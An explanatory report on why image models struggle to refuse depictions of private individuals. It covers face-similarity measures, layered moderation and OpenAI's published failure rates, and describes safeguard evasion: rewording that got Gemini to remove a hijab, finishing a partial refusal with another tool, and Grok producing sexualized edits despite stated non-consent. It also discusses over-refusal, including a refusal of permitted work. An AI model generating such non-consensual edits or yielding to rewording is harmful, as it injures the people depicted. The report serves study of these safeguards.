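# Technical limits of stopping image models from depicting private individuals

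## Why is a private person harder to protect than a celebrity?

An image model is a program that makes pictures from a typed sentence, or from a sentence and a photo. Within seconds, it returns an image that can pass for a photograph. Most uses are harmless, but the same program can put a real person into a scene that never happened, without that person's knowledge.

A company can list celebrities' names, collect a few press photos of each and set its software to refuse to depict them. Such a list does not include private individuals, meaning people who are not widely known and whose names and faces a model or service usually has no way to recognise.

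The software would have to refuse to produce a likeness, which is a depiction from which people who know someone would recognise them, whether by their face or by something else. In *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) reviewed lawsuits dating back to 1858 and found no objective test for when a picture counts as somebody's likeness. Courts ask whether viewers would identify the person. In one case, a man sued the rapper Cardi B over an album cover showing his back tattoos on a model whose face was out of view. The court let the jury decide whether people could tell it was him.

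### From a sentence to a picture

Many image models work by removing noise. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, describe a typical recipe, that of the company Black Forest Labs. An encoder first compresses each training picture into a shorter set of numbers, x. The training software then mixes x with random noise, ε, in varying proportions:

z = (1 − t)x + tε

At t = 0 the mixture z is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The model receives the mixture, the value of t and a text, and predicts ε − x, the direction from the picture to the noise. After millions of these predictions, it can generate a picture by starting from pure noise and taking small steps in the opposite direction. The user's sentence steers each prediction, and a decoder then turns the resulting numbers into pixels. The software doesn't look up any photographs during this process. Whatever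 the model has retained of a person's appearance is spread through its weights, the numbers that training adjusted.

Some systems are built differently. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones. This difference matters little for likenesses, because both designs can take a photo as part of the request.

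A reference image is a photo that a user supplies to guide the model. In FLUX.1 Kontext, the encoder compresses this photo like any other picture and appends the result to the numbers for the picture in progress. At every step, the model can use the photo, the text prompt and the unfinished picture without changing its weights. If the user supplies no photo, the same network makes a picture from text alone.

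Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, traced how information moves from a reference photo to a new picture inside the later model FLUX.2. Colours and artistic style passed through the part of the network that handles the text, while faces mostly took a direct path from photo to picture. From the text part alone, the researchers could always recover the reference colour but never the person's identity, although broad traits such as race did come through. The text path still affected likeness. Cutting it destroyed the likeness in 46% of the tasks with people, compared with 77% when the direct path was cut. Because the user supplies the face as a photo, the written prompt may mention only "this woman" and a beach, which gives a filter that reads only text no way to identify her.

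### Four routes to a likeness

The oldest way to get an image model to depict someone is to type their name, which works if the training data included enough captioned photos of them. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many photos that takes. They counted the training pictures of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, generated 1,000 images of each person with versions of the model Stable Diffusion, and compared the results with real photos. Resemblance stayed near zero for people with few training pictures, then jumped once there were enough. The jump came at 364 pictures for celebrities and 234 for politicians in two older versions, and at 527 and 369 in a newer one. The published version of the study, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), reports thresholds of 200 to 700 pictures across four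 models, for faces and art styles together. As a check, the researchers trained models on new subjects with varying numbers of pictures, and the thresholds were within about 10% of the estimates.

Few private individuals have hundreds of captioned photos on the open web. Even that many may not be enough for a model to learn their likeness, because the photos have to show the person clearly. One woman in the 2024 study appeared in 706 training images but alone in only six, and the model drew her badly. The thresholds come from models with public training data, which are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

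Web search could weaken this accidental protection. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*, OpenAI's 2026 model can search the web while it works on a picture, so it is no longer limited to what it learned in training. Google's Nano Banana 2 can also look up reference pictures, but The Decoder reported that this image search does not work for people. When a model can search, its ability to find a little-known person's face from their name depends partly on what the company allows.

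A user can also try to depict a private person by describing them in detail, but this usually works poorly because a description of age, build, hair and a crooked nose fits many people. It works better when the user knows the person well, since a distinctive tattoo, a uniform and the right shop front may be enough for colleagues to identify the person.

When a user supplies a reference photo, it no longer matters that the subject is obscure. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) describes current editors as able to extract a person from a single photo and insert them into a new scene, with no training on that person. In tests on unaltered photos, human raters judged 89% of FLUX.2's attempts to move a subject into a new scene successful, across 150 tasks that included defamatory and violent ones. The figure for FIBO-Edit, a smaller editor, was 59%. The people in the source photos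 were computer-generated, which makes them a fair stand-in for private individuals because no model could have learned their names. The technique is still improving. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, lists among the new model's advances that users can change a picture's setting or style and keep more of its details.

Personalization adapts a model to depict one particular face using a small set of photos. One method trains the model further on the photos, often storing the result in a small add-on file called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The other adds a component that processes images of faces.

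In 2024, the photo route looked much weaker. Bariach and colleagues classified systems that year by "indexical sufficiency", meaning whether the model itself contains enough information about a person to depict them. Photo-based tools such as "nudify" apps did not need that information, but according to the researchers they could typically alter only the area around the face. The researchers therefore suggested looking to third parties and the platforms where pictures circulate to address harms that came from add-ons or photos. That made sense when the flexible models needed a name and the photo tools were crude. A general-purpose editor can now work from a photo of anyone with the flexibility of those models, so the company that runs it again has a central role in preventing these harms.

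### When do two faces match?

Software compares faces by way of a face embedding, a list of numbers computed from a face so that photos of one person give lists that are close together and photos of different people give lists that are far apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by each list's length as a vector. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. For example, one photo of Anna might give (0.6, 0.8, 0), another photo of her (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a photo of Ben (0, 0.28, 0.96). All three vectors have length 1, so the division changes nothing. Anna's two photos score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Her first photo and Ben's score 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the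 first pair as a match and reject the second.

*MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026), a study of face replacement for film, found that a genuine photo of the target person scored 0.677 for facial similarity. Generated pictures can come close to that. In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) tested hosted models on about 300 people. Given one clear photo and asked for a new scene, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 averaged 0.64 and Nano Banana 2 averaged 0.50. The most-pictured celebrities in the 2024 Stable Diffusion study, drawn by name, reached 0.5 at best. The comparison is rough because Ren and colleagues score each result against an average of several photos, which tends to raise the number. They also work for Phota Labs, which sells an identity profile to add to such models, so they have no reason to overstate how well the models do without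 it. With the profile, GPT-Image-2 rose to 0.78.

A high score does not guarantee that the picture looks like the person. Cheng and colleagues tested a face-swapping program, InSwapper, that scored 0.715, higher than the real photo. Their own method scored only 0.601, but raters found its faces more like the target in 98% of judgements. InSwapper works by injecting a face embedding into the picture, which may be why it does well on a test based on face embeddings. Recognition software can also miss a wrong mouth or jaw, and hairstyle affects its results.

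Friends and relatives recognise a person's face more reliably than strangers do. *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments* recounts a 2011 experiment in which people sorted photos of two Dutch celebrities. British participants, who did not know the celebrities, mistook photos of one person for several people, while Dutch participants correctly sorted the photos into two piles. In another experiment, described in *More than a sum of parts*, people who knew the subjects personally matched photos to poor security-camera images with around 90% accuracy, and strangers did significantly worse on the same pictures. *The influence of familiarity on memory for faces and mask wearing* gives the usual explanation, that seeing someone many times under varied conditions builds a memory that works even in bad light and at odd angles.

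A private individual is harmed mainly when people who know them, such as classmates, an employer or family, see the image. Those viewers are the most likely to recognise a small or blurred figure, but the software gets worse on such pictures, which makes protection hard to automate. GPT-Image-2's similarity scores fell from about 0.71 for large faces to 0.56 for small ones. Some of that drop is real loss of likeness, but the score alone doesn't measure how much a sister would still recognise.

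### No list, and no sign of consent

Refusing a request requires someone who controls how the model is used. A hosted service runs the model on the provider's computers, where the provider can check both the request and the result. Anyone can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model, and Grebe and colleagues point out that a user can run an open-weight image editor locally with no moderation.

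Even a hosted service that checks everything needs a list of the people it is meant to protect. Public figures are few enough to list. To cover everyone else, the provider would have to build a biometric database that includes people who may never have heard of the service, and a database that large would produce matching errors. Without it, the service can't tell whose face is in an uploaded photo.

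Even knowing the name of the person in a photo would not show whether she had consented to an edit. A woman who uploads her own holiday photo and asks for a different background sends the same pixels and the same words as a former partner who saved the photo from her profile, and nothing in the file shows whether she gave permission. Her consent may also cover only some edits, since she may be happy with a new background and appalled by the next request. Grebe and colleagues similarly argue that altering a model so it can no longer produce a chosen person or thing restricts what it can draw in general, whereas consent to editing concerns individual images.

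### Refusing what?

People who want image models to "refuse to depict private individuals" can mean different things by that, and a system may do well on one meaning and fail on another.

The broadest aim is to refuse any depiction of a real person. OpenAI came close to this for uploads when it launched its video model in September 2025. Its *Sora 2 System Card* describes restrictions on uploaded images that feature a photorealistic person. This aim is technically the easiest because the check has to detect a person but not identify one. To meet it reliably, a service would have to detect nearly every real person in an uploaded photo, including figures in the background and faces half turned away, and block attempts to depict real people by name or description. Refusing all such depictions would also stop people from editing their own portraits.

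Refusing to depict people without their consent is closer to what most people probably want. To do this reliably, a service must almost never allow pictures of people who did not agree, while usually allowing pictures of those who did. It has to establish who is shown and whether that person agreed to this particular use. Consent cannot be determined from the image alone, so reliability depends on outside evidence, such as a verified account, and on how hard that evidence is to fake.

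A rule against harmful depictions depends on an image's content, not on whether the person shown consented. In its April 2026 safety document, *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, OpenAI treats political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people as violations of its usage policies. Bariach and colleagues sort the harms into seven groups: damage to reputation, sexual harms, child sexual abuse imagery, threats to security such as blackmail, misrepresentation of someone's looks or culture, misinformation, and the burden of having to deny a false picture. Some of these harms, especially sexual ones, can begin when the picture is made, while damage to reputation generally requires other people to see it.

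A classifier can look for nudity or blood, but it has a much harder time with harm that depends on circumstances. A picture of a man with a beer is usually harmless, but it could hurt him if he is a recovering alcoholic in a custody dispute. If the aim is to prevent harmful depictions, a system can therefore be reliable only in the sense that it catches nearly all of the harm visible in the picture or the request. It is meant to allow a harmless-looking picture even if the person shown would not have consented to it.

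A filter's success rate per request can overstate how well it protects someone, because a user can try again. Suppose a filter stops 95% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries twenty times then has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a provider can suspend an account after the third refusal. But the person in the photo is protected only if every attempt fails, and usually won't learn of any attempt until one has succeeded.

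## How do hosted image services decide to refuse, and how often do they fail?

A hosted service can stop a picture at several points because the request, any uploaded photo and the finished image all pass through the provider's computers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes how the company does this in ChatGPT and reports how many forbidden pictures got through in its tests. A second card covers the newer Images 2.5.

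### What happens to a request

Suppose someone uploads a photo of a colleague and asks ChatGPT to show her slumped drunk at the office party. In Images 2.0, safety classifiers first check whether the request breaks OpenAI's policies. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. If the classifiers flag the request as a violation, the user gets a refusal and the image model never runs.

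Requests that pass go to a monitor, a separate model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies. The monitor examines both the text and the uploaded photo, and generation stops if either breaks a rule. Checking the photo matters for editing because it can break a policy even when the typed request is harmless.

After the image model makes a picture, the same monitor checks it before the user sees it. Because this check examines the picture itself, it can catch details that the request only implied or that the image model added by itself.

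Images 2.0 also has a "thinking" mode, in which a reasoning model plans the picture before it is generated. OpenAI trained that model to turn forbidden requests into acceptable ones, so the user may get an acceptable picture, such as one of an ordinary office party, instead of a refusal.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI uses a language model to check requests at the first step, and it has added an analysis of the uploaded photo and the request together. This matters for private individuals because a portrait of the colleague and a request for a woman asleep beside an empty bottle are each harmless alone. Only a check that considers both can detect that the user wants to embarrass a particular person.

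All of these checks compare content with rules. Neither card describes a step that determines who is in a photo or whether that person agreed to the edit.

### What the rules cover

OpenAI's ban on sensitive deepfakes applies to "real people", so on paper it protects private individuals as much as public figures. The Images 2.5 card also lists "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the things its safeguards should prevent, but doesn't define "fabricated". Taken literally, the word could cover almost any edit of a photo, yet ChatGPT allows people to edit portraits.

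Google's rules for developers do depend on fame. Google Cloud's documentation describes the safeguards for the image models that businesses can build into their own products. The model may decline a request, or a filter may block the prompt or the finished image. The "celebrity" filter category blocks photorealistic pictures of famous people at both stages. The "people/face" category blocks pictures of anyone if the request's settings disallow people. No category specifically covers recognisable people who aren't famous. The "personal information" category covers text such as credit card numbers and home addresses, not likenesses.

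A private individual therefore depends on Google's content filters and on its general policy, which forbids harassment, bullying and the facilitation of non-consensual intimate imagery. These offer real protection against a fake nude, but they protect against a fake photo of somebody at a political rally only if the system can detect that the user means to harass that person.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has announced a narrower measure. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini Removed a Hijab From an AI-Generated Image* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, describes it as a block on requests to digitally undress real people, with bikinis as an example of revealing clothing. The measure followed a wave of such pictures on X in January. It doesn't depend on fame either, but it addresses one kind of harm.

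Blocking by name is much simpler when the list is short. According to Greene et al. (2025), OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests to depict the four members of the two major-party tickets in the month before the 2024 US election. The figure counts only refusals, so it doesn't measure how many requests for the same people succeeded.

### OpenAI's own results

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures across all its policy categories, and the image model generated pictures from them. An automated grader judged the pictures by the consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI then worked out which of the forbidden pictures each check would have stopped.

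| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 | 357 |
| Caught by the request check | 529 | 222 |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 | 406 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of violating images | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

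In standard mode, a hostile prompt had a 0.9% chance of showing the user a forbidden picture. The rate was low largely because most of the prompts failed to make the model produce one. When the model did produce a forbidden picture, both checks missed it 3.9% of the time. Someone who could make the model produce a forbidden picture every time would have a success rate closer to 3.9%, assuming the checks worked equally well on those pictures.

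The two checks complement each other imperfectly. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 violating pictures, and the request check caught 60 of them (69%). The request check caught 77% of all violating pictures, so each check was somewhat more likely to miss pictures that the other missed. If their errors had been unrelated, about 20 pictures would have got past both checks instead of 27.

Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden images, which OpenAI credits to training the model to turn bad requests into acceptable ones. But the checks missed a larger share of the forbidden images that remained, probably because the model had already deflected the blatant requests and left the ambiguous ones, although the card includes no test of this. The total of 6,944 images also overstates the variety of the test, because many came from repeated prompts. OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts again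 after the first run gave too few violations to measure.

The Images 2.5 card compares two new models, called Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0. It reports how often a hostile prompt led to an unsafe picture that the safeguards failed to block. These are the overall results and the policy areas closest to likeness abuse:

| Policy area | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
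| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Other | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

None of the differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant, though the newer models appear to do better. The rate of sexual images fell from 2.07% to 0.52%. The card gives no counts, but those percentages would fit a set of 193 prompts, with four failures for the old model and one for Sunburst. If so, a few more or fewer failures could erase or reverse the difference.

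Images 2.0 also scores worse in the newer card than in its own, at 1.64% against 0.9%, probably because the test set or the grading changed. Within the newer card, Sunburst scores 1.09%, which suggests that the safeguards improved. Comparing that figure with the 0.9% from April would suggest that they got worse.

The "Other" category includes compromising depictions of real people, along with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to talk the model out of its rules, and requests based on images. Sunburst's 1.64% is an average across the whole category, so the rate for real people could be well above it or close to zero. The rate for private individuals could differ from the rate for real people overall, since a system may recognise a president's face but not a caretaker's. Neither card gives a figure for private individuals, and Google Cloud's documentation gives no failure rates.

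### What a 1% failure rate allows

Repeated attempts also add up when the failure rate is near 1%, and a person with a grudge could make a hundred in an evening. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% after ten attempts, 50% after 69, 63% after a hundred and 95% after 300.

Real attempts can be far from independent. At one extreme, 1% of prompts might always work and the other 99% never. Repeating a failed prompt would then gain nothing, and the user would have to find a different one. Users also learn from refusals, which raises their chances over time, while account suspensions lower them. OpenAI describes suspending accounts in some cases of repeated misuse, but that passage is about biological weapons risks, and the card doesn't set out a comparable rule for likenesses.

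The expected number of failures across a service doesn't depend on whether the outcomes of requests are independent of each other. If users make 100,000 forbidden requests in a month and 1% succeed, the service produces about 1,000 forbidden pictures, whether they go to 1,000 people or to 20 persistent ones.

OpenAI's prompts were also a fixed set, whereas an attacker can search for the ones that work best. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) used an automated attack on hosted models from OpenAI and Google and reached success rates of up to 13%, confirmed by human reviewers. However, it tested content categories such as nudity and violence, not whether a picture depicted a particular person.

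### Election tests

Much of the outside testing in 2026 concerned the US midterm elections. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested image generators in the spring and again in October. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that every tool in the spring round produced convincing fakes. These included images of someone filling a drop box with postal ballots, a federal memo about millions of people who supposedly had no right to vote, and a raid on a voter registration event.

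*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that when the researchers reran their tests on six generators in October, they found real safety improvements only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Meta AI did worse than before. It produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text.

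These tests were about invented events and documents. Faces of private individuals are a different problem, so the results can't be used to estimate how often someone could get a fake picture of a neighbour. They do show weaknesses in layered moderation that are unrelated to elections.

One kind of failure is inconsistency between versions of the same product, since a user can choose the version with the weakest safeguards. In the spring, one version of ChatGPT refused to make a fake government memo without a label marking it as fictional, and would not remove the label when the researchers asked. A faster version removed it. OpenAI had fixed this inconsistency by October.

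Partial refusals can also fail. When the researchers asked Runway, another image service, for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, it returned the scene with ordinary mail instead. They easily changed the mail to ballots with another company's tool. A provider can check only the steps on its own computers, and each step may look innocent by itself.

The cartoon safeguard gave mixed results too. OpenAI introduced it to make fake election scenes less useful as evidence while still allowing satire. Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, tested it for Gizmodo and got a plausible photorealistic fake on the first attempt at making one. A CNET reporter who tried the feature earlier got only the cartoon. Two reporters' results can't establish a failure rate, but they show that one successful test is weak evidence that a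 safeguard works.

Generating a cartoon instead of a realistic image is a poor compromise for private individuals. It may keep an invented ballot theft from passing as news footage, but a cartoon of a schoolgirl can still be a likeness, and her classmates can laugh at it even if they know the scene never happened.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested pictures of named candidates. Its *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. This contrasts sharply with OpenAI's 1% and with the Brennan Center's praise in the same month. The three tests used different prompts and standards, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. OpenAI averaged over many kinds of forbidden content, and an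 average can hide a category in which the safeguards rarely work. Depictions of real people could be such a category, and the "Other" row would not reveal it.

### When the picture itself looks harmless

In October 2026, the Guardian reported a test much closer to the situation of a private individual. The test came after Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally, posted an altered photo of a Muslim woman crossing a street. She wore a hijab and a full-length dress in the original, but his version showed her with her hair visible and her arms bare. The Guardian could not establish which software, if any, had made the change.

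The newspaper's reporters then asked chatbots to remove the hijab from a picture of a woman. Bot Mutiny recounts that ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini at first refused, replying that it could not alter a real person's appearance without their consent, but it made the edit after the request was reworded. Anthropic's Claude, which has no image generator, replied that it would not make such an edit. *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026) gives the same results for ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini.

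The reporters used an AI-generated picture of a woman, so they violated nobody's privacy, but this leaves some doubt about how the services would treat a real photo. Gemini's refusal suggests that it treated the picture as real, and it still eventually made the edit. The reporters also made only a handful of requests, enough to show that the edit was possible but not how often it would succeed.

ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT said that removing a dress would expose her body, whereas removing a hijab changes a head covering. Chatbots don't reliably describe the filters behind their refusals, but this explanation fits the results. The safeguards recognised nudity but had no equivalent rule for hair. For a woman who covers her hair, a picture without the hijab may be as much of a violation, which ChatGPT acknowledged in later answers.

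There is a similar gap for swimwear. Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (December 2025), an item in an e-commerce newsletter, relayed reports that users were altering photos of clothed women to show them in bikinis, despite both companies' policies against non-consensual use of likenesses. A nudity filter can't distinguish such a picture from an ordinary holiday photo, because the picture is wrong only in that the woman wasn't wearing a bikini and didn't agree to be shown in one.

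A provider can respond by adding a rule for each harm that emerges. A check that compares the uploaded photo with the result could look for a missing hijab as easily as a missing shirt. The Guardian's other requests suggest that this approach can be patchy. ChatGPT readily removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. Gemini initially declined to remove the turban, then did so, and it removed the habit even though its earlier refusal had applied to head coverings in general. Commenting on the results for the Guardian, Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate saw a gap in chatbot guidelines. She said that removing a hijab is "still harmful" even though it may not clearly break a platform's rules.

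More rules would help with harms that many people share, but not with those that depend on one person's circumstances. They would also wrongly refuse some requests. For example, a rule against removing hijabs from photos could stop a woman who no longer wears one from editing her own old photos.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests to remove a head covering from a portrait, and 100 come from people who don't have permission. If the photos and wording don't distinguish the two groups, a filter that allows the edit will let through 100 requests made without permission, and a filter that forbids it will refuse 900 made with permission. A more accurate image classifier can't help, because the pictures don't show who has permission. The service needs other information, such as proof that the person in the photo owns the account.

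The published failure rates leave out this kind of harm. OpenAI's grader checked whether pictures broke policy, so an ordinary-looking edit that breaks no content rule counts as safe. The 99.1% of outputs rated safe in the Images 2.0 test could therefore include any number of pictures that a real subject would have objected to, if there had been one.

### Refusing too much

Providers could reduce unwanted likenesses by refusing more requests. Before 2025, this would have affected ChatGPT's users less, because they mostly described the pictures they wanted in words. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), published in March with the company's new image generator, lists the ability to transform existing images among the generator's advances and warns that the new capabilities bring new risks. Photo editing is useful largely because so many photos have people in them. A service that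 refused to edit any photo of a person would turn away a father restoring a wedding picture as well as a stalker.

A looser rule still produces many wrong refusals, because most requests are harmless. For example, a service might receive a million requests to edit people's photos in a day, 1,000 of them abusive. A filter that catches 96% of the abusive requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest would block 960 abusive edits and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten refusals would be wrong.

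Suppose the provider then lowers the threshold so that the filter catches 99% of the abuse but wrongly refuses 5% of other requests. It would stop 30 more abusive edits and turn away almost 40,000 more honest users. These numbers are invented, and a good filter may do much better, but because honest requests far outnumber abusive ones, stopping a little more abuse means refusing many more honest users. A company that competes for users therefore has a reason to keep its filters loose.

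Neither of OpenAI's 2026 cards reports how often the safeguards refuse harmless requests, so the size of the trade-off in practice remains unclear. Every prompt in the tests was an attempt to get something forbidden. The Images 2.0 test produced 2,427 pictures in standard mode that the grader found acceptable, but the card doesn't report how many of them the checks would have blocked.

Refusals can block legitimate requests. Gemini refused when Pearl asked for the fake election scene, and it would have refused a satirist too. Its first answer in the Guardian's test was arguably also a wrong refusal, because it cited the missing consent of a woman who did not exist.

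## What happened when popular services let users alter photos of strangers?

A test with a few dozen prompts can show that a safeguard fails, but not how many people will exploit the failure. Two episodes in 2026 give better evidence of that, because each involved a large social network whose users could make pictures of one another. In the first, the chatbot Grok posted large numbers of edited photos on X. In the second, Meta's Muse Image for three days let people generate pictures of strangers from their Instagram usernames.

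### Editing by reply

Grok has its own account on X, which users can tag in a reply to ask a question or request a picture, and it answers in public. According to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025. Anyone who saw a stranger's photo could then reply with a request to change it, and Grok would post the altered version in the same thread. The user didn't need to save the photo, install anything or know the person's name.

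*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok was not the author of the original post. People therefore mostly used Grok under somebody else's post, but many only asked it questions, so the figure doesn't measure the share of edits that strangers requested.

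Requests for Grok to undress women grew through December. On the 31st, Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times report, used an analytics company's data to count the images Grok posted. There were 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on 31 December, about 14 times as many.

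### Counting the pictures

Several groups estimated how many of these images were sexualized. The Times journalists used one AI model to detect women in 525,000 of them and another to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's counts. Bouchaud had Google's Gemini classify another 20,000 images and checked 100 of them manually. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted for 24 hours in early January.

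| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec – 8 Jan | Sexualized images of women | At least 1.8 million (41% of images) |
| CCDH | 29 Dec – 8 Jan | Sexualized images of anyone | About 3.0 million (65%) |
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec – 1 Jan | People in minimal attire | 53% of the sample, 81% of them women |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |

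The Times estimate works out to about 8,300 images an hour and CCDH's to about 11,400, so the three volume estimates agree to within a factor of two. Random error explains little of the gap, and the definitions matter far more. CCDH found 12,995 sexualized images in a sample of 20,000, so chance would move its total by about 30,000 in either direction. CCDH included men and children, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualized. Its total would therefore include a woman who asked Grok to put her in a swimsuit. None of the four counts established who had consented.

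The figure for children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of apparent children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Because the count is small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for errors in judging ages. Bouchaud's sample gave a lower rate. Gemini classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, a group that includes 18-year-old adults. A manual check of those images found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. The two studies covered different days and used different definitions. Some later accounts omit the uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but CCDH's figure was a central estimate, not a minimum, and its category included swimwear.

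Most of the people shown were probably not famous, so blocking celebrities' names would have protected very few of them. Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6% of Bouchaud's images, and Bouchaud concluded that the rest mostly showed regular users or minor influencers. Gemini may have missed people known only in one country, but even if it missed half of the public figures, most of the people shown would still be private individuals.

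### The restrictions, one by one

On 8 January, X imposed its first restriction, limiting Grok's image creation on X to paying users. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users, who had made 22% of the images before the change, made virtually all of them afterwards. The paywall did not restrict what paying users could request. Virginia alleges in its complaint that the abuse continued and that X "simply made that generation profitable".

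On 14 January, X announced that nobody could use the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Images of people in minimal attire had fallen from about half of AI Forensics' first sample to below 10% by 13–14 January. The drop is hard to attribute to the announced rule because it had already happened by the day of the announcement. X may have introduced the filter before announcing it, or paying users may have been making different requests.

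About a week later, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok was largely ignoring requests for bikinis but still producing images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. One would expect this from a rule about particular garments. The new rule didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, which still generated sexual content in private.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a Reuters test of the chatbot. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain submitted fully clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases (82%). In 31 of those 45, the reporters had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. A second round on 27 and 28 January produced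 29 images from 43 attempts (67%).

Reuters couldn't tell whether the lower rate came from a model change, a policy change or luck. If the attempts were independent, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The refusals were also hard to interpret because Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In others, it gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew a different person who appeared to be computer-generated.

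X also announced in January that it would block requests by country, in unspecified places "where such content is illegal". Reuters reported its American and British results together, so they don't show whether this block worked. Such a block normally depends on the requester's location, so it would do little for a woman in a protected country if the man editing her photo is elsewhere. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok itself by 12 January and the Philippines followed, but Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its changes.

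In March xAI limited image generation to subscribers in the app and on the website as well. Grok still removed a hijab in the Guardian's October tests.

### The company's account and the investigations

In January xAI answered Reuters' questions about the images with the stock phrase "Legacy Media Lies". *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July the company sued a man over sexualized images of adults and children made with Grok. By November xAI had become SpaceX Super Intelligence, a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company, and it gave a fuller answer, quoted in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). It blamed users who had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections, that its classifiers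 now screened every prompt and checked every output, and that it acted against accounts and notified law enforcement.

Workarounds are a poor explanation for millions of images, though some users surely did get around the safeguards. AI Forensics found that Grok had responded to simple requests, and Reuters reporters got their pictures even though they openly stated that the subject objected.

In its statement, the company says only that its protections should refuse "explicit images of minors or real people". A photo of a clothed colleague edited to show them in a bikini may not count as explicit, so every classifier could work as designed and still allow it.

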